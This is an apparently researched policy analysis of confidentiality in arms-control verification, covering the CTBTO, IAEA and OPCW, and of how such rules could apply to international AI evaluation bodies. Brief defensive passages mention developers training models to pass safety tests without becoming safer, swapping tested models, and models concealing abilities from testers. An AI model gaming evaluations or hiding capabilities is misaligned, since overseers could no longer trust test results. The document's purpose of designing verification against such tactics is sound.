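The CTBTO faced a harder problem in February 2026, when the American official Thomas DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, that China had carried out a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020. He said that China had also prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons and had used "decoupling" to hide its activities, which means exploding a device in a large underground cavity so that less energy reaches the surrounding rock as seismic waves. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, notes that this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations under the treaty.

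GMA News reported that China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, did not directly address the charge at first. He said Beijing had always acted prudently and responsibly on nuclear matters.

The CTBTO (2026) issued a statement by Floyd on the same day about "possible nuclear tests with yields in the hundreds of tonnes" on 22 June 2020. Floyd said that the network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear weapon test at that time, and that later analysis had not changed this. He added that the network could detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield.

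On 17 February the American official Christopher Yeaw gave the time as 9:18 GMT and the magnitude as 2.75. The CTBTO (2026) then published a second statement by Floyd, who said that the network had detected two very small seismic events at that time, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and "with this data alone" the CTBTO could not assess their cause with confidence.

Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds it unclear why Floyd first said the network had detected nothing that indicated an explosion, and then announced two events. He suggests that the Americans and the secretariat may have been in contact. A simpler explanation is that Yeaw had just told everyone the exact time to check. The two statements can also both be true, because the first was about tests of hundreds of tonnes and the second about much smaller signals. But few readers of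 the first would have guessed that the network had recorded anything.

### What the recordings could show

The American case relied on recordings from a station in the CTBTO's network, at Makanchi in Kazakhstan. According to the Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026), Yeaw called the event a probable explosion because it resembled earlier explosions more than earthquakes, and said it did not look like mining. Other governments could check this for themselves, because they had been entitled to the same recordings for more than five years.

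NORSAR published its own analysis two days after Yeaw first gave the details. It found strong compressional waves, which push and pull the rock, compared with shear waves, which move it from side to side. Explosions can produce this pattern, but so can natural earthquakes, especially in data from a single station. NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. According to Osugi, NORSAR estimated the size at 3 to 15 tonnes of TNT.

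*China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German research institute SWP, takes the accusation more seriously. It cites an American estimate of 10 tonnes and reasons that decoupling can make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller than it is:

- 10 tonnes × 20 = 200 tonnes
- 10 tonnes × 40 = 400 tonnes

It then treats a yield of 200 to 400 tonnes as a strong sign that the explosion was nuclear, because permitted experiments with chemical explosives are less powerful. This argument is partly circular. The yield is that large only if China decoupled the explosion, and China would have had little reason to decouple an explosion that was not a secret nuclear test. Applying the same multiplication to NORSAR's range gives 60 to 600 tonnes, so the yield is very uncertain even if the explosion was decoupled.

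SWP also argues that the second signal could have come from the cavity collapsing after the blast. That explanation fits poorly with the CTBTO's coordinates, which put the two events roughly 60 kilometres apart, because a cavity collapses at the site of the explosion. The coordinates may be badly wrong, since NORSAR warned that the location was hard to establish, but in that case they also cannot support the claim that the events took place under the test site.

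The sources also disagree about where the event happened. SWP places it beneath the Lop Nur test site, while the Deep Cuts Commission's *Preserving the moratorium on explosive nuclear weapons tests* puts the CTBTO's locations more than 100 kilometres from the site's northern edge. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found no conclusive evidence for or against the allegation in satellite images. CSIS also searched several geological databases and found no seismic event at the site that day.

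An explosion is possible, but this evidence does not prove that there was a nuclear one. The United States may be keeping better evidence secret to protect its sources. If so, other governments have the same CTBTO data as the United States but not all of its evidence against China.

### How governments used the CTBTO's statements

On 11 February, China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, said that Floyd's first statement "fully demonstrates" that the accusation was groundless, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026). The statement did not demonstrate this, because a network that can reliably identify tests of 500 tonnes or more cannot rule out a smaller or well-decoupled one.

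After the second statement, a journalist asked the foreign ministry about the two seismic events. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, called the accusation unsubstantiated and entirely groundless, but this time did not cite the CTBTO (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on February 25, 2026*). Chinese officials also said repeatedly that Washington wanted a pretext for resuming its own tests. President Trump had called for testing "on an equal basis" in October 2025, although his energy secretary later said that this would not include nuclear explosions. Even if Washington did want a pretext, that would not establish what happened in 2020.

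The secretariat is supposed to leave judgements to states, but a statement that it found nothing "consistent with" a nuclear test sounds like a judgement, and China quoted it as one. The first statement would have been harder to misuse if the secretariat had said plainly in it that the network might miss a test below 500 tonnes or record signals that it could not explain. Floyd did explain this to the Conference on Disarmament on 23 February, when he said that the system registers extremely small events but cannot determine the origin of all of them, and that it "was never meant to stand alone" (Floyd, 2026, *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*).

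The treaty offers other ways to deal with a disputed signal, but only once it enters into force. Had it been in force, China could have been required to answer questions from the United States or the organisation, and the Executive Council could have sent inspectors. States could also voluntarily announce large chemical explosions to avoid suspicion. This would be useful for experiments such as the one the United States carried out underground on 30 September 2026, which used chemical explosives to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026) reported the announcement.

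Until then, more openness depends on what governments offer. Yeaw said China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its Nevada site. According to SWP, China and Russia also declined the Biden administration's invitation to send observers to Nevada. By August, the United States had not paid its 2026 contribution to the CTBTO, although its public case against China relied on one of the network's stations.

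## International AI bodies and the information they would hold

No international organisation can yet inspect an AI developer as the OPCW inspects a chemical plant. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) notes that AI has no international regulator. Since 2025, governments have created two AI institutions intended to have a worldwide role, one inside the United Nations and one led by China. Neither is responsible for checking what developers do, so neither has yet had to protect developers' confidential information.

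### The United Nations panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence and an annual meeting called the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance. Under its resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Each year they write one report summarizing existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. Governments, companies and others then discuss the report at the Dialogue, which lasts up to two days. The panel and the Dialogue may deal only with non-military matters.

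The resolution contains no rule on confidential information, and it gives the panel no power to inspect sites or demand documents. Its provisions on information all promote openness. For example, candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, and donors' contributions are to be public.

A panel that summarises published research mostly doesn't need secrecy rules, but the resolution also lets it consult outside experts informally. If an engineer at an AI company told a panel member about an unreported accident, nothing in the resolution would stop that member from repeating it. UN employees cannot sit on the panel, so its members do not have the staff contracts through which the IAEA and the OPCW impose secrecy. The General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms during its eighty-second session, and could add a secrecy rule then.

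The United States objected even to this limited body. A speaker named Lovelace, giving the American position, said, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to authoritarian influence, according to the Inquirer. Lovelace also complained that the selection of members had not been transparent. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said that three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. Persuading the United States to accept a body that reads companies' internal records will probably be much harder than persuading it to accept this panel, which reads published papers.

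### China's new organisation

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that it operates outside the UN system and names Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan among the founders. By November, WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to a foreign ministry spokesman cited by Yicai (2026). Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month, Vesti (2026) reported. WAICO's members are still setting it up.

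RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists the organisation's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software. A Chinese spokesman emphasised practical help for developing countries. According to a Kazakh government notice carried by Mail.ru (2026), the organisation's work is limited to civilian purposes.

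None of these descriptions mentions inspections or rules for confidential information. This is weak evidence that the agreement lacks them, because a short summary could easily omit a confidentiality clause. But the listed functions would involve collecting little confidential information anyway, since a technical standard is useful only if people can read it.

*World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026), a commentary, describes WAICO as open to all sovereign states, which would make it universal like the three arms control bodies. Iran and Vietnam signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University (2026). These accounts do not name the United States as a signatory. Without US membership, WAICO would have no agreed right of access to the American companies that develop many of the most capable models, even if its members later decided to introduce verification.

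National AI institutes are closer to verification work. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that many countries had launched institutes to measure the risks of advanced AI and improve the tests for them, and that the American institute planned to lead an international network. The network's limited membership may make it easier to share sensitive results, because each member has to trust fewer governments, but governments outside it have to rely on what the members choose to publish.

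### What a verifying body would hold

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes, without endorsing, an example of a rule that states might adopt. It would require developers to stop training a large model once the model's ability to carry out cyber-attacks reached a certain level on an objective test.

To check compliance, an international AI body would need to know where the large collections of specialised chips are, what developers are training on them, and how each model scored on its tests. The body's finding might say only that a model was below the limit. Other governments would want to see the test questions and the model's answers before they believed the finding, and some of those answers might be working attack programs.

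The table lists the main kinds of information an international AI body might acquire. Model weights, in the last row, are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model.

| Information | Whose secret it is | Is it hazardous detail? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware inventory: chips, servers and other equipment in a data centre | The developer or the data centre's operator, and the state if the site does military work | Usually not, though an exact location could help an attacker |
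| Training declaration: which model, how much computing power, which methods | The developer | Only if it shows how to reproduce a dangerous model |
| Incident report: an accident or a case of misuse | The developer, the victims and sometimes the users | Yes, if a reader could repeat the attack |
| Evaluation score | The developer, until it publishes the score | No, but a high score shows thieves which model to steal |
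| Test questions | Whoever wrote the test | Sometimes, especially if the answers come with them |
| Model outputs | The developer and the testers | Yes, if the model has succeeded at a dangerous task |
| Security weaknesses in a model or a company's network | The developer, and anyone else with the same weakness | Yes, at least until someone repairs them |
| Model weights | The developer, unless it has released them | Yes, if the model has dangerous abilities |

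Unlike most of the secrets that the IAEA and the OPCW protect, test questions belong to the inspectors. A developer that obtained them could train its model to fail them, or to pass a safety test without becoming any safer. The IAEA faced a similar problem when, by its account, Iran acquired questions that inspectors were planning to ask. If test questions leak, the testers have to write new ones and may no longer be able to compare new models with older models.

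Model outputs are harder to handle because the testers may create the hazardous information. A chemical plant inspector samples something the plant has already made, whereas a tester who asks a model for an attack program may get a working one that did not exist before. Testing a weak model produces little that needs protecting, but a capable model's outputs are both the best evidence for the testers' finding and the most dangerous material to circulate.

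As with a weapon design, the owner's consent doesn't make publication safe. Suppose a model under test finds a flaw in software that hospitals use for patient records. The AI company did not write that software and cannot accept the risk on the hospitals' behalf. The software's maker needs to hear about the flaw quickly, but a strict need-to-know rule written for governments might exclude the maker, which is neither a member state nor the company under inspection.

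Some information is also confidential only temporarily. Krawec notes that developers regularly publish system cards, documents that describe a new model's abilities, its risks and how the company tested it. A test score that would interest competitors in March may appear in a system card in May. The same model's weights could remain valuable for years, and a company that releases them cannot take them back.

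Under Baker's rule, a public report could give the score, the model version, the number of attempts and the test conditions. It would have to leave out the attack programs and probably the questions. Readers would know what the testers concluded and roughly how, but could not repeat the test.

### Would governments accept the exposure?

Baker examined whether fear of exposing secrets would make AI agreements impossible to verify, and concluded that it would not, given enough preparation. Nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of nuclear weapon bases. A data centre's address may also be sensitive, but by this reasoning it is no more sensitive than these sites. States in nuclear agreements have also let inspectors work close to sensitive information.

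The precedents show that governments can accept such risks. But Baker was writing in 2023, before the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites. Whether or not leaks contributed to those attacks, a government with a militarily important data centre may now find the nuclear example less reassuring.

Wasil and colleagues compared five agreements on technologies with both civilian and military uses, and found that each involved a trade-off between openness and secrecy. The United States, for instance, rejected a proposed way of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because it was worried about proprietary information. The convention still has no formal inspections, which makes companies' secrets safer but also makes it easier for a government to hide violations. A secret Soviet weapons programme went undetected under the convention until defectors exposed it.

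Wasil and colleagues expect states to allow more transparency about AI as they come to see its risks as greater. This is plausible for accidents and terrorism, which governments share an interest in preventing, but less convincing for military advantage. A government that thought an AI model might decide the outcome of a war would badly want to inspect its rivals' models, but would be just as reluctant to show its own.

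### Showing inspectors less

One way to protect confidential information is to design verification so that inspectors need to see less of it. Baker considers mechanisms built into advanced chips that could help to check rules on training, and cites research by Shavit suggesting that they might work while preserving privacy. In principle, a body could then learn whether a training run had obeyed a rule without reading the developer's records. The method needs more research, and someone would still have to visit data centres to check that the chips were genuine and that nobody had tampered with them. The method would therefore reduce inspectors' exposure to secrets but not remove it.

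Two longer reports on verification followed in July 2025. Baker and four co-authors set out six layers of verification for large-scale AI development and deployment, and Harack, Trager and Reuel published *Verification for International AI Governance*. Krawec cites the Baker report on methods including tamper-proof chips, human inspectors and cryptographic signatures. The inspectors would still need managed access. The CTBTO uses signatures against tampering, but they would not stop anyone who can open a record from leaking it.

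Krawec's study is the most detailed attempt to borrow from the IAEA. She looked for an AI equivalent of each of 24 tools that the agency uses to evaluate states. For each equivalent, she considered how technically difficult it would be, whether it would need cooperation between countries, who would support it and how soon it could start. The study discusses three examples at length.

| IAEA tool | Who gets the information at the IAEA | Krawec's version for AI | Her feasibility rating |
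|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source Information System | The agency's analysts | A public database of news, research, company announcements and similar material | High |
| Voluntary Reporting Scheme | The agency | Developers publish more about their models | Medium |
| Physical Inventory Listing | The agency, in confidence | Developers or data centres report their hardware in confidence | Low |

Only the hardware report would be confidential. Krawec reasons that developers would be more willing to take part if the body kept their inventories private, as the IAEA does with states' declarations. That seems right, but "confidential" could mean that the report stays inside a secretariat or that it goes to every member government under a classification marking. A chip company might oppose the second arrangement even if it accepted the first.

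The two public tools are riskier than they are rated. Under voluntary reporting, Krawec would encourage developers to publish incident reports and specific results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. A company could safely publish how often the testers succeeded, but if it published the instructions that worked, other people could use them, possibly against other companies' models too. Krawec would keep a list of servers secret, but some red-team results need stricter protection than that list.

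The database raises the smaller problem of how to handle leaked information. At the IAEA, software gathers news reports, scientific papers and social media posts, and analysts confirm or discard each item. Krawec's public version would help researchers who cannot afford to collect such material themselves. But she includes leaked information among the possible contents, and republishing a leaked document would spread the breach further. The database's editors would need a rule for leaks before they received any.

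### Is the nuclear model wrong for AI?

Several writers reject the idea of an "IAEA for AI". Krawec cites, among others, Horowitz and Kahn's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. She summarises the usual objections as differences in technology, enforceability and the role of states.

AI models are much harder to account for than nuclear material. Uranium and plutonium are fairly rare and give off radiation, which Baker says makes them unusually easy to track. An inspector can find a gap in the accounts if uranium is missing, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place and creates no such gap. Chips are a better parallel, because they are physical objects and developers need thousands of them to train a large model. Even with a perfect inventory of chips, though, an inspector would know how much a developer could train but not what it has trained.

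Krawec, who does not argue for or against an IAEA for AI, replies that critics usually judge the institution as a whole, although some of its tools could be useful separately. Open-source analysis and voluntary reporting, for example, do not depend on measuring radiation. Many confidentiality rules don't either, so a need-to-know rule can protect a training record as well as the layout of an enrichment hall.

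The objection that the IAEA deals with governments is harder to answer, because private companies hold most of the secrets in advanced AI. An AI body could promise confidentiality to the American or Chinese government and still, like the OPCW, give companies no remedy of their own.

Krawec's ratings also point to a limit on borrowing single tools, since the tools that handle real secrets need an institution. She considers the hardware report unlikely in the short term because it needs a central body with the power to demand it. Researchers could start the public database immediately, but it has little need for the IAEA's secrecy rules.

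Baker suggests beginning with a limited institution and extending it later. The strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones, and inspections to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons covered only research reactors at first. The UN panel or WAICO might conceivably develop in the same way, though each would need a very different mandate. The IAEA had an advantage that the UN panel lacks, because its Statute forbade staff to disclose industrial secrets more than a decade before the NPT greatly expanded what they would learn.

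## Which confidentiality mechanisms would suit AI findings

The table compares how the three arms control bodies handle secrets and lists the main cases in which secrecy or trust in the data broke down.

| | IAEA | OPCW | CTBTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the underlying data | The secretariat, except for documents that stay on the state's premises | The secretariat, though every member also gets the declarations | The secretariat and every signatory |
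| Who gets findings | The Board and sometimes the UN Security Council; the public gets general conclusions | All members in politically important cases; the public may get a summary | Every signatory gets the secretariat's analysis and draws its own conclusion |
| Who classifies | The secretariat, under a regime that the Board endorsed | The state that supplied the information | Nobody grades the monitoring data; an inspected state could ask for protection |
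| Who judges breaches | The Additional Protocol names nobody, and there is no independent commission | The director general, then a commission whose reports are not binding | There is no separate commission |
| Failures | Early leaks of reports on Iran since 2005; documents that the agency says Iran acquired (2025) | Russia's public use of a laboratory result (2018); the Douma leaks (2019) | Russian stations that fell silent (2019); China's use of an incomplete statement (2026) |

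No company is known to have lost a manufacturing secret to an inspector in any of these failures. Most of the documents that became public were findings, or evidence in a dispute about a finding, and somebody had a political reason to release them. This pattern may partly reflect which failures become public, since a competitor that bought a process diagram would keep quiet about it. The bodies also had little success in finding out who leaked to the press, so an AI body should not rely on the threat of punishment to protect its files.

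The three bodies differ most in how much harm disclosing their underlying data could do. A seismic record is much safer to share than the layout of an enrichment hall. An AI body would hold both kinds of information. A data centre's power readings, like a seismic record, are relatively safe to share, while a model's answers to a dangerous question may be closer to a weapon design. A single confidentiality rule would either restrict the power readings needlessly or expose the answers.

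### One finding, three routes

Suppose an international AI body tests a company's commercial model and finds that it substantially helps someone trying to make a biological weapon. The body now holds the test questions, the model's answers and specialists' judgements of those answers.

Under the IAEA's approach, all of this would stay in the secretariat. The director general would tell a board of about 35 governments which version of the model had failed, how many specialists had judged its answers and how far they had agreed. A board member that distrusted the secretariat could question the method and whether the conclusion followed from the figures, but it could not check the figures. A government outside the board could check nothing, even if the model was on sale in its country. A hostile government would learn which model to steal or misuse, but not what to ask it. It might learn this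 even without a seat on the board, because the IAEA's reports on Iran have repeatedly reached the press within about a day.

If an international AI body followed the OPCW's approach to the 2018 Salisbury case, it would send every member a classified report and publish a summary. A distrustful state could see how the testers had kept their records, where the specialists had disagreed and whether the public summary was fair. The developer's government would read the same text as its rivals and would complain if it was wrong. A hostile state would also learn whatever the classified report contained, which in 2018 included the nerve agent's name and structure. If the AI body attached the model's worst answers, it would be sending them to more than 190 governments, but if it left them out, no government could judge for itself whether they were dangerous.

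Under the CTBTO's approach, every member would receive all the data. Any state with competent biologists could judge the answers, and a state with access to the model could repeat the test, so nobody would have to trust the secretariat. But a hostile state, or a thief who broke into the least secure ministry, would get the model's most dangerous answers and the questions that produced them. Developers would eventually get the questions too and could train new models on them, which would ruin the test. This approach is unsuitable for such a finding, although the body could still use it for harmless measurements.

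All three routes have a difficulty that the OPCW did not face in Salisbury, where announcing that a nerve agent had been used did not help anyone obtain it. If an AI body announces that a particular model helps with biological weapons, malicious users learn which model to use. The body should therefore tell the developer first and allow it a short period to block the help or withdraw the model. This period should be fixed, because a company with a profitable product has a strong incentive to ask for more time. If the developer has already released the weights, nobody can withdraw them, and delay only gives governments time to prepare while users remain unaware of the danger.

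The OPCW's approach looks best for the finding as a whole, provided the answers are not circulated with the report. A panel of perhaps ten specialists, including some from rival countries, could read the answers in one secure room and state whether the report described them fairly. A distrustful government would still have to trust someone, but that could be a scientist it had helped to choose. The panel would work less well for governments with no specialist on it, and its members would remember the answers after they left the room.

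### An illustration of leak risk

The more people who can read a document, the more likely it is to leak. Suppose each reader has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in any year, independently of the others. This figure is invented, because nobody has measured how often people with access to such documents leak them. The chance that none of *n* readers leaks the document in a year is 0.999ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

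| Readers | Who they might be | Chance of a leak in one year | Chance over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A panel of specialists | 1% | 5% |
| 175 | Five people in each of 35 delegations | 16% | 58% |
| 1,000 | About as many as Iran said could open IAEA reports online in 2021 | 63% | 99% |

Readers often keep documents on the same computers, so their risks are not independent, and one break-in can expose everybody's copy. Suppose the server that holds the file also has a 2% chance of a break-in each year. The yearly risk of a leak then rises from about 1% to about 3% with ten readers, but only from 63% to 64% with 1,000. When a file has very few readers, the server may be a greater risk than the readers.

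Political crises also affect many readers at once, because several governments may want the same document to come out. If leaks cluster, more years will pass without any leak than the formula predicts, but a bad year will have several. The number of readers may also change how each behaves, because someone who is one of 1,000 suspects has less to fear from an investigation than one of ten. If 0.1% is right for the small group, it is probably too low for the large one.

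The formula also does not account for differences in how harmful leaks are. A 63% chance of a leak is tolerable for a report that the body plans to publish next month, but not for a set of answers that could still help someone make a weapon years from now.

### Which rules an AI body could borrow

| Mechanism | Verdict | Main change or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum requests | Usable | Ask to run the model before asking for its weights |
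| Examination on the owner's premises | Usable with changes | Prove that the model under test is the one in use, and hide the questions from the owner |
| Managed access | Usable with changes | Restrict what hidden code can do |
| Classification by the supplier | Unsuitable | The owner's consent does not make hazardous detail safe |
| Clearance notice | Usable with changes | Clear a pool of testers in advance |
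| Blinded laboratories | Usable with changes | Disguise the model's style as well as its name |
| Layered reports | Usable with changes | Add a layer for hazardous detail that only a few people can read |
| Research contracts | Usable with changes | Exclude dangerous answers and live test questions |
| Disputes commission | Usable with changes | Let companies bring cases |
| Record of dissent | Usable | Send it to everyone who gets the report |

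Diplomats have already tried to transfer rules of this kind to a new field. In the 1990s and 2000, they negotiated a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. *Article IV* (Pearson and Sims, 2000) reproduces its confidentiality rules, which closely resemble the OPCW's but are stricter in places. Staff would have had to promise secrecy indefinitely after leaving, rather than for five years. The secretariat would have recorded every access to a confidential file and kept the record for ten years. It could not have handled any confidential information until the member states had approved the rules, whereas the IAEA's Board approved wider access in 1997 before the agency's confidentiality rules were complete.

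An AI body could adopt all three of these provisions. But Wasil and colleagues recount that the United States rejected the protocol out of concern for proprietary information, despite its strict rules. Some governments will object to inspections even if the inspectors protect confidential information well.

#### Collecting the information

A rule of minimum requests suits AI well because testers can learn a lot about what a model does without holding a copy of it. Some questions require more access. For example, testers may want to examine the calculations inside a model to see whether it is concealing an ability, which usually requires the weights. The body could ask for such access only when ordinary testing has left a specific question open.

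The IAEA examines sensitive designs on the owner's premises, and AI testers could similarly work on the developer's own computers. The developer could present a safer model than the one it sells, as a state could show inspectors an altered drawing. The body can guard against this by comparing hashes of the two models. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The developer can also read test questions that arrive on its computers. The usual remedy is a contract in which the developer promises not to record them, but the testers have to trust the developer to keep that promise.

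Managed access would let a developer hide code unrelated to the test. At a chemical plant, an inspector can usually see that a covered machine is standing still, but hidden code might be copying the test questions while it appears to do something else. An AI body would therefore need technical proof that the hidden code cannot send anything out.

#### Deciding who may read it

The OPCW's rule that the supplier of information chooses its classification would work badly for test results. The testers produce the results by questioning the model, so the developer is not really the supplier. A developer that could classify the results would be tempted to choose a high level for an embarrassing one, and might choose too low a level for a dangerous one it had not understood.

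The draft biological weapons protocol also let the state that supplied the information, or was its subject, choose the classification level, but its criteria would be useful to an AI body. These were the damage that disclosure might do and the advantage it might give to a state or person. The second criterion covers hazardous detail even when disclosure wouldn't harm the owner. An AI body could use these criteria to set the level itself, and leave developers the right to mark their own trade secrets. It would also need a way for members to challenge a level that looked too high, because a secretariat, like a company, can use classification to hide its mistakes.

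The OPCW gives a state 30 days' notice before clearing an analyst, but the state cannot veto the clearance. Under the draft protocol, a state could have refused the analyst in writing within the same 30 days. The OPCW's version is better for AI, since a government protecting its leading company could otherwise refuse every capable tester. But a month is a long time when a model is about to go on sale. The draft exempted inspectors whom the states had already accepted, and an AI body could extend this approach by clearing a pool of testers before it knew which models they would examine. It should also notify the companies, which are more likely than their governments to know that a tester recently worked for a competitor.

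#### Testing and reporting

An AI body could give specialists answers from several models, without naming the models, and mix in some answers of known quality, much as the OPCW sends control samples to its laboratories. The specialists might still recognise a model by its style, so the body would have to rewrite or reformat the answers without changing their meaning, which is difficult with technical text. The body should also state in its public summary that it used controls, which the OPCW did not do in April 2018.

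America's standards institute, NIST, is trying a related form of blinding. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a July 2026 scheme in which outside experts supply test data for tasks in fields such as genomics and quantum science. NIST runs models on the data in a closed environment so that no developer can train on it. A foreign government would still have to trust an American agency to run the test.

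An international AI body could use research contracts like the CTBTO's to give outside scientists access to scores, incident statistics and retired test questions. The contracts would not protect dangerous answers well, because penalizing a researcher for passing on the data would not undo the leak. The contracts' ban on publishing raw data would also need an exception for sharing it with other researchers who want to repeat a study under the same contract.

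An AI body should copy the test-ban treaty's rule that inspectors' differing observations go to every party. The OPCW had no clear procedure of this kind for Douma in 2019. Honest testers can disagree about many things in an AI evaluation, such as whether an answer would help someone without training. A dissent should have the same classification as the evidence it discusses.

#### Settling disputes

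A commission like the OPCW's would be useful if companies could go to it directly rather than through their governments. The draft biological weapons protocol would have let a state act when a leak had harmed its companies or citizens, and take the case to a commission if 60 days of consultation failed. The negotiators had not yet agreed whether to allow a waiver of the organisation's immunity. A waiver might have let an injured company sue the organisation.

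An AI commission could hear companies directly and award compensation up to a fixed limit. Member states might resist, since they would pay for it, and a rich developer could use repeated complaints to slow down the testers. The commission would need the power to dismiss weak complaints quickly, and a complaint should not suspend a finding about public safety. The OPCW's commission deals only with disclosures, but an AI commission should also hear from member states that think the secretariat is hiding too much.

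### Checking a claim without seeing the data

Some of these problems would be less serious if a government could confirm a test result without seeing the questions, the answers or the model's weights. Researchers have built working systems that allow this, but only on a small scale.

#### Secure enclaves

The most relevant experiment is the one that Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, carried out with a secure enclave. An enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that not even the computer's owner can read it. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates that let outsiders recognise a signature from a genuine one. A test then goes as follows:

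1. The developer or the testers start an enclave, usually on a rented computer.
2. The chip computes a hash of the software in the enclave and signs it.
3. Each side checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the software it agreed to.
4. The developer sends in the weights and the testers send in the questions, both encrypted.
5. Each side approves the code that will run, and the enclave releases the results only to those who were due to receive them.

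Either side may want to hide part of its code from the other. The method allows this if the hidden part uses only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. A tester who cannot read the code can then still know that it is not copying the questions, which would give managed access the technical proof it needs.

In August 2026, Google announced a pilot of double-blind AI evaluations (Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). It tested its model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on questions from a closed safety benchmark that no model had ever processed. The evaluator was AVERI, a nonprofit institute that campaigns for independent audits. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test of the same model with its own private questions. The method has advanced quickly since a 2024 trial in which the British safety institute and the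 AI company Anthropic used the very old model GPT-2 and five rows of test data. AVERI's founder and others have also proposed a scale of four assurance levels, from one that roughly matches current practice to one that would be "treaty-grade" (The Decoder, *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*).

The pilot was still some way from the standard a treaty would require. Google could not rebuild all of the model's software from open-source parts within the project, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect all of the code. Google's own services also signed and checked the proof of what was in the enclave, so the testers had to place some trust in the company they were hiding the questions from. Staff from Google and AVERI helped write the study, which reports no attempt by an outside team to break the system.

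The pilot was also limited to a single graphics chip. The largest models need many chips working together, and the researchers have not yet extended the method to such clusters. According to Trask and colleagues, the effort spent on legal agreements and code review was a bigger obstacle than computing costs.

Enclaves also do little to keep evaluators' staff from seeing hazardous answers. The pilot's method hid the questions from Google and the weights from AVERI, but AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and judged them. If an evaluator tested whether a model would help with weapons, its staff would likewise read whatever the model wrote.

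*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier prototype that ran three standard benchmarks in an enclave. It also sets out a design for a public log that would link each result to the hashes of the model and the test. Customers could then check that the model answering their questions was the one that had passed. An AI body could use such a log to catch a developer that submits one model for testing and sells another.

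The prototype was slow because the enclave had no graphics chip. It produced 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics chip, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12. The researchers also had to compress a fairly small model to make it fit, which lowered its score on a general knowledge test from 58.9% to 51.4%. They expect a system with suitable graphics chips to cost as little as five times the normal amount.

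Governments that distrust each other's chip makers could run the same test in enclaves from several manufacturers, and each could accept the result from the enclave it trusts. But every enclave would then hold the secrets, and Schnabl and colleagues point out that one broken enclave is enough to leak them. Adding enclaves therefore increases both trust in the result and the risk of a leak, as adding human readers does.

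#### Mathematical proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that it ran a particular calculation correctly without revealing the private inputs, and it does not depend on a trusted chip. The developer first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without showing them. It then runs the model and produces a proof that those weights gave the resulting answer. Anyone can check the proof, usually within a few seconds.

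Producing the proof takes the most time. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews the published systems, one of which took 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed a text of 2,048 tokens. At that rate, a test with 1,000 texts of that length would take about nine days on one graphics chip. The leading models are far larger, with over a trillion parameters according to Trask and colleagues. The review also lists a company's claim of 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion parameters. If that is correct, proving time will matter much less, but the claim comes from a blog post without peer review.

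A proof also covers only the calculation. It can show that a committed model gave a certain answer, and perhaps that a program scored the answer correctly, but not that a biologist was right to call the answer dangerous. A finding about biological weapons depends heavily on such judgements, so an international AI body would still need a panel of specialists.

These techniques also cannot make a poor test informative. A government could be certain that a model had scored 12% and still not know how dangerous it was. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from results beyond the specific settings of the test.

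#### Watching the hardware

A body may also need to know whether a developer has declared all its large models. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six partly overlapping ways to check this and other rules:

- security features built into the chips;
- devices that intercept data passing between chips;
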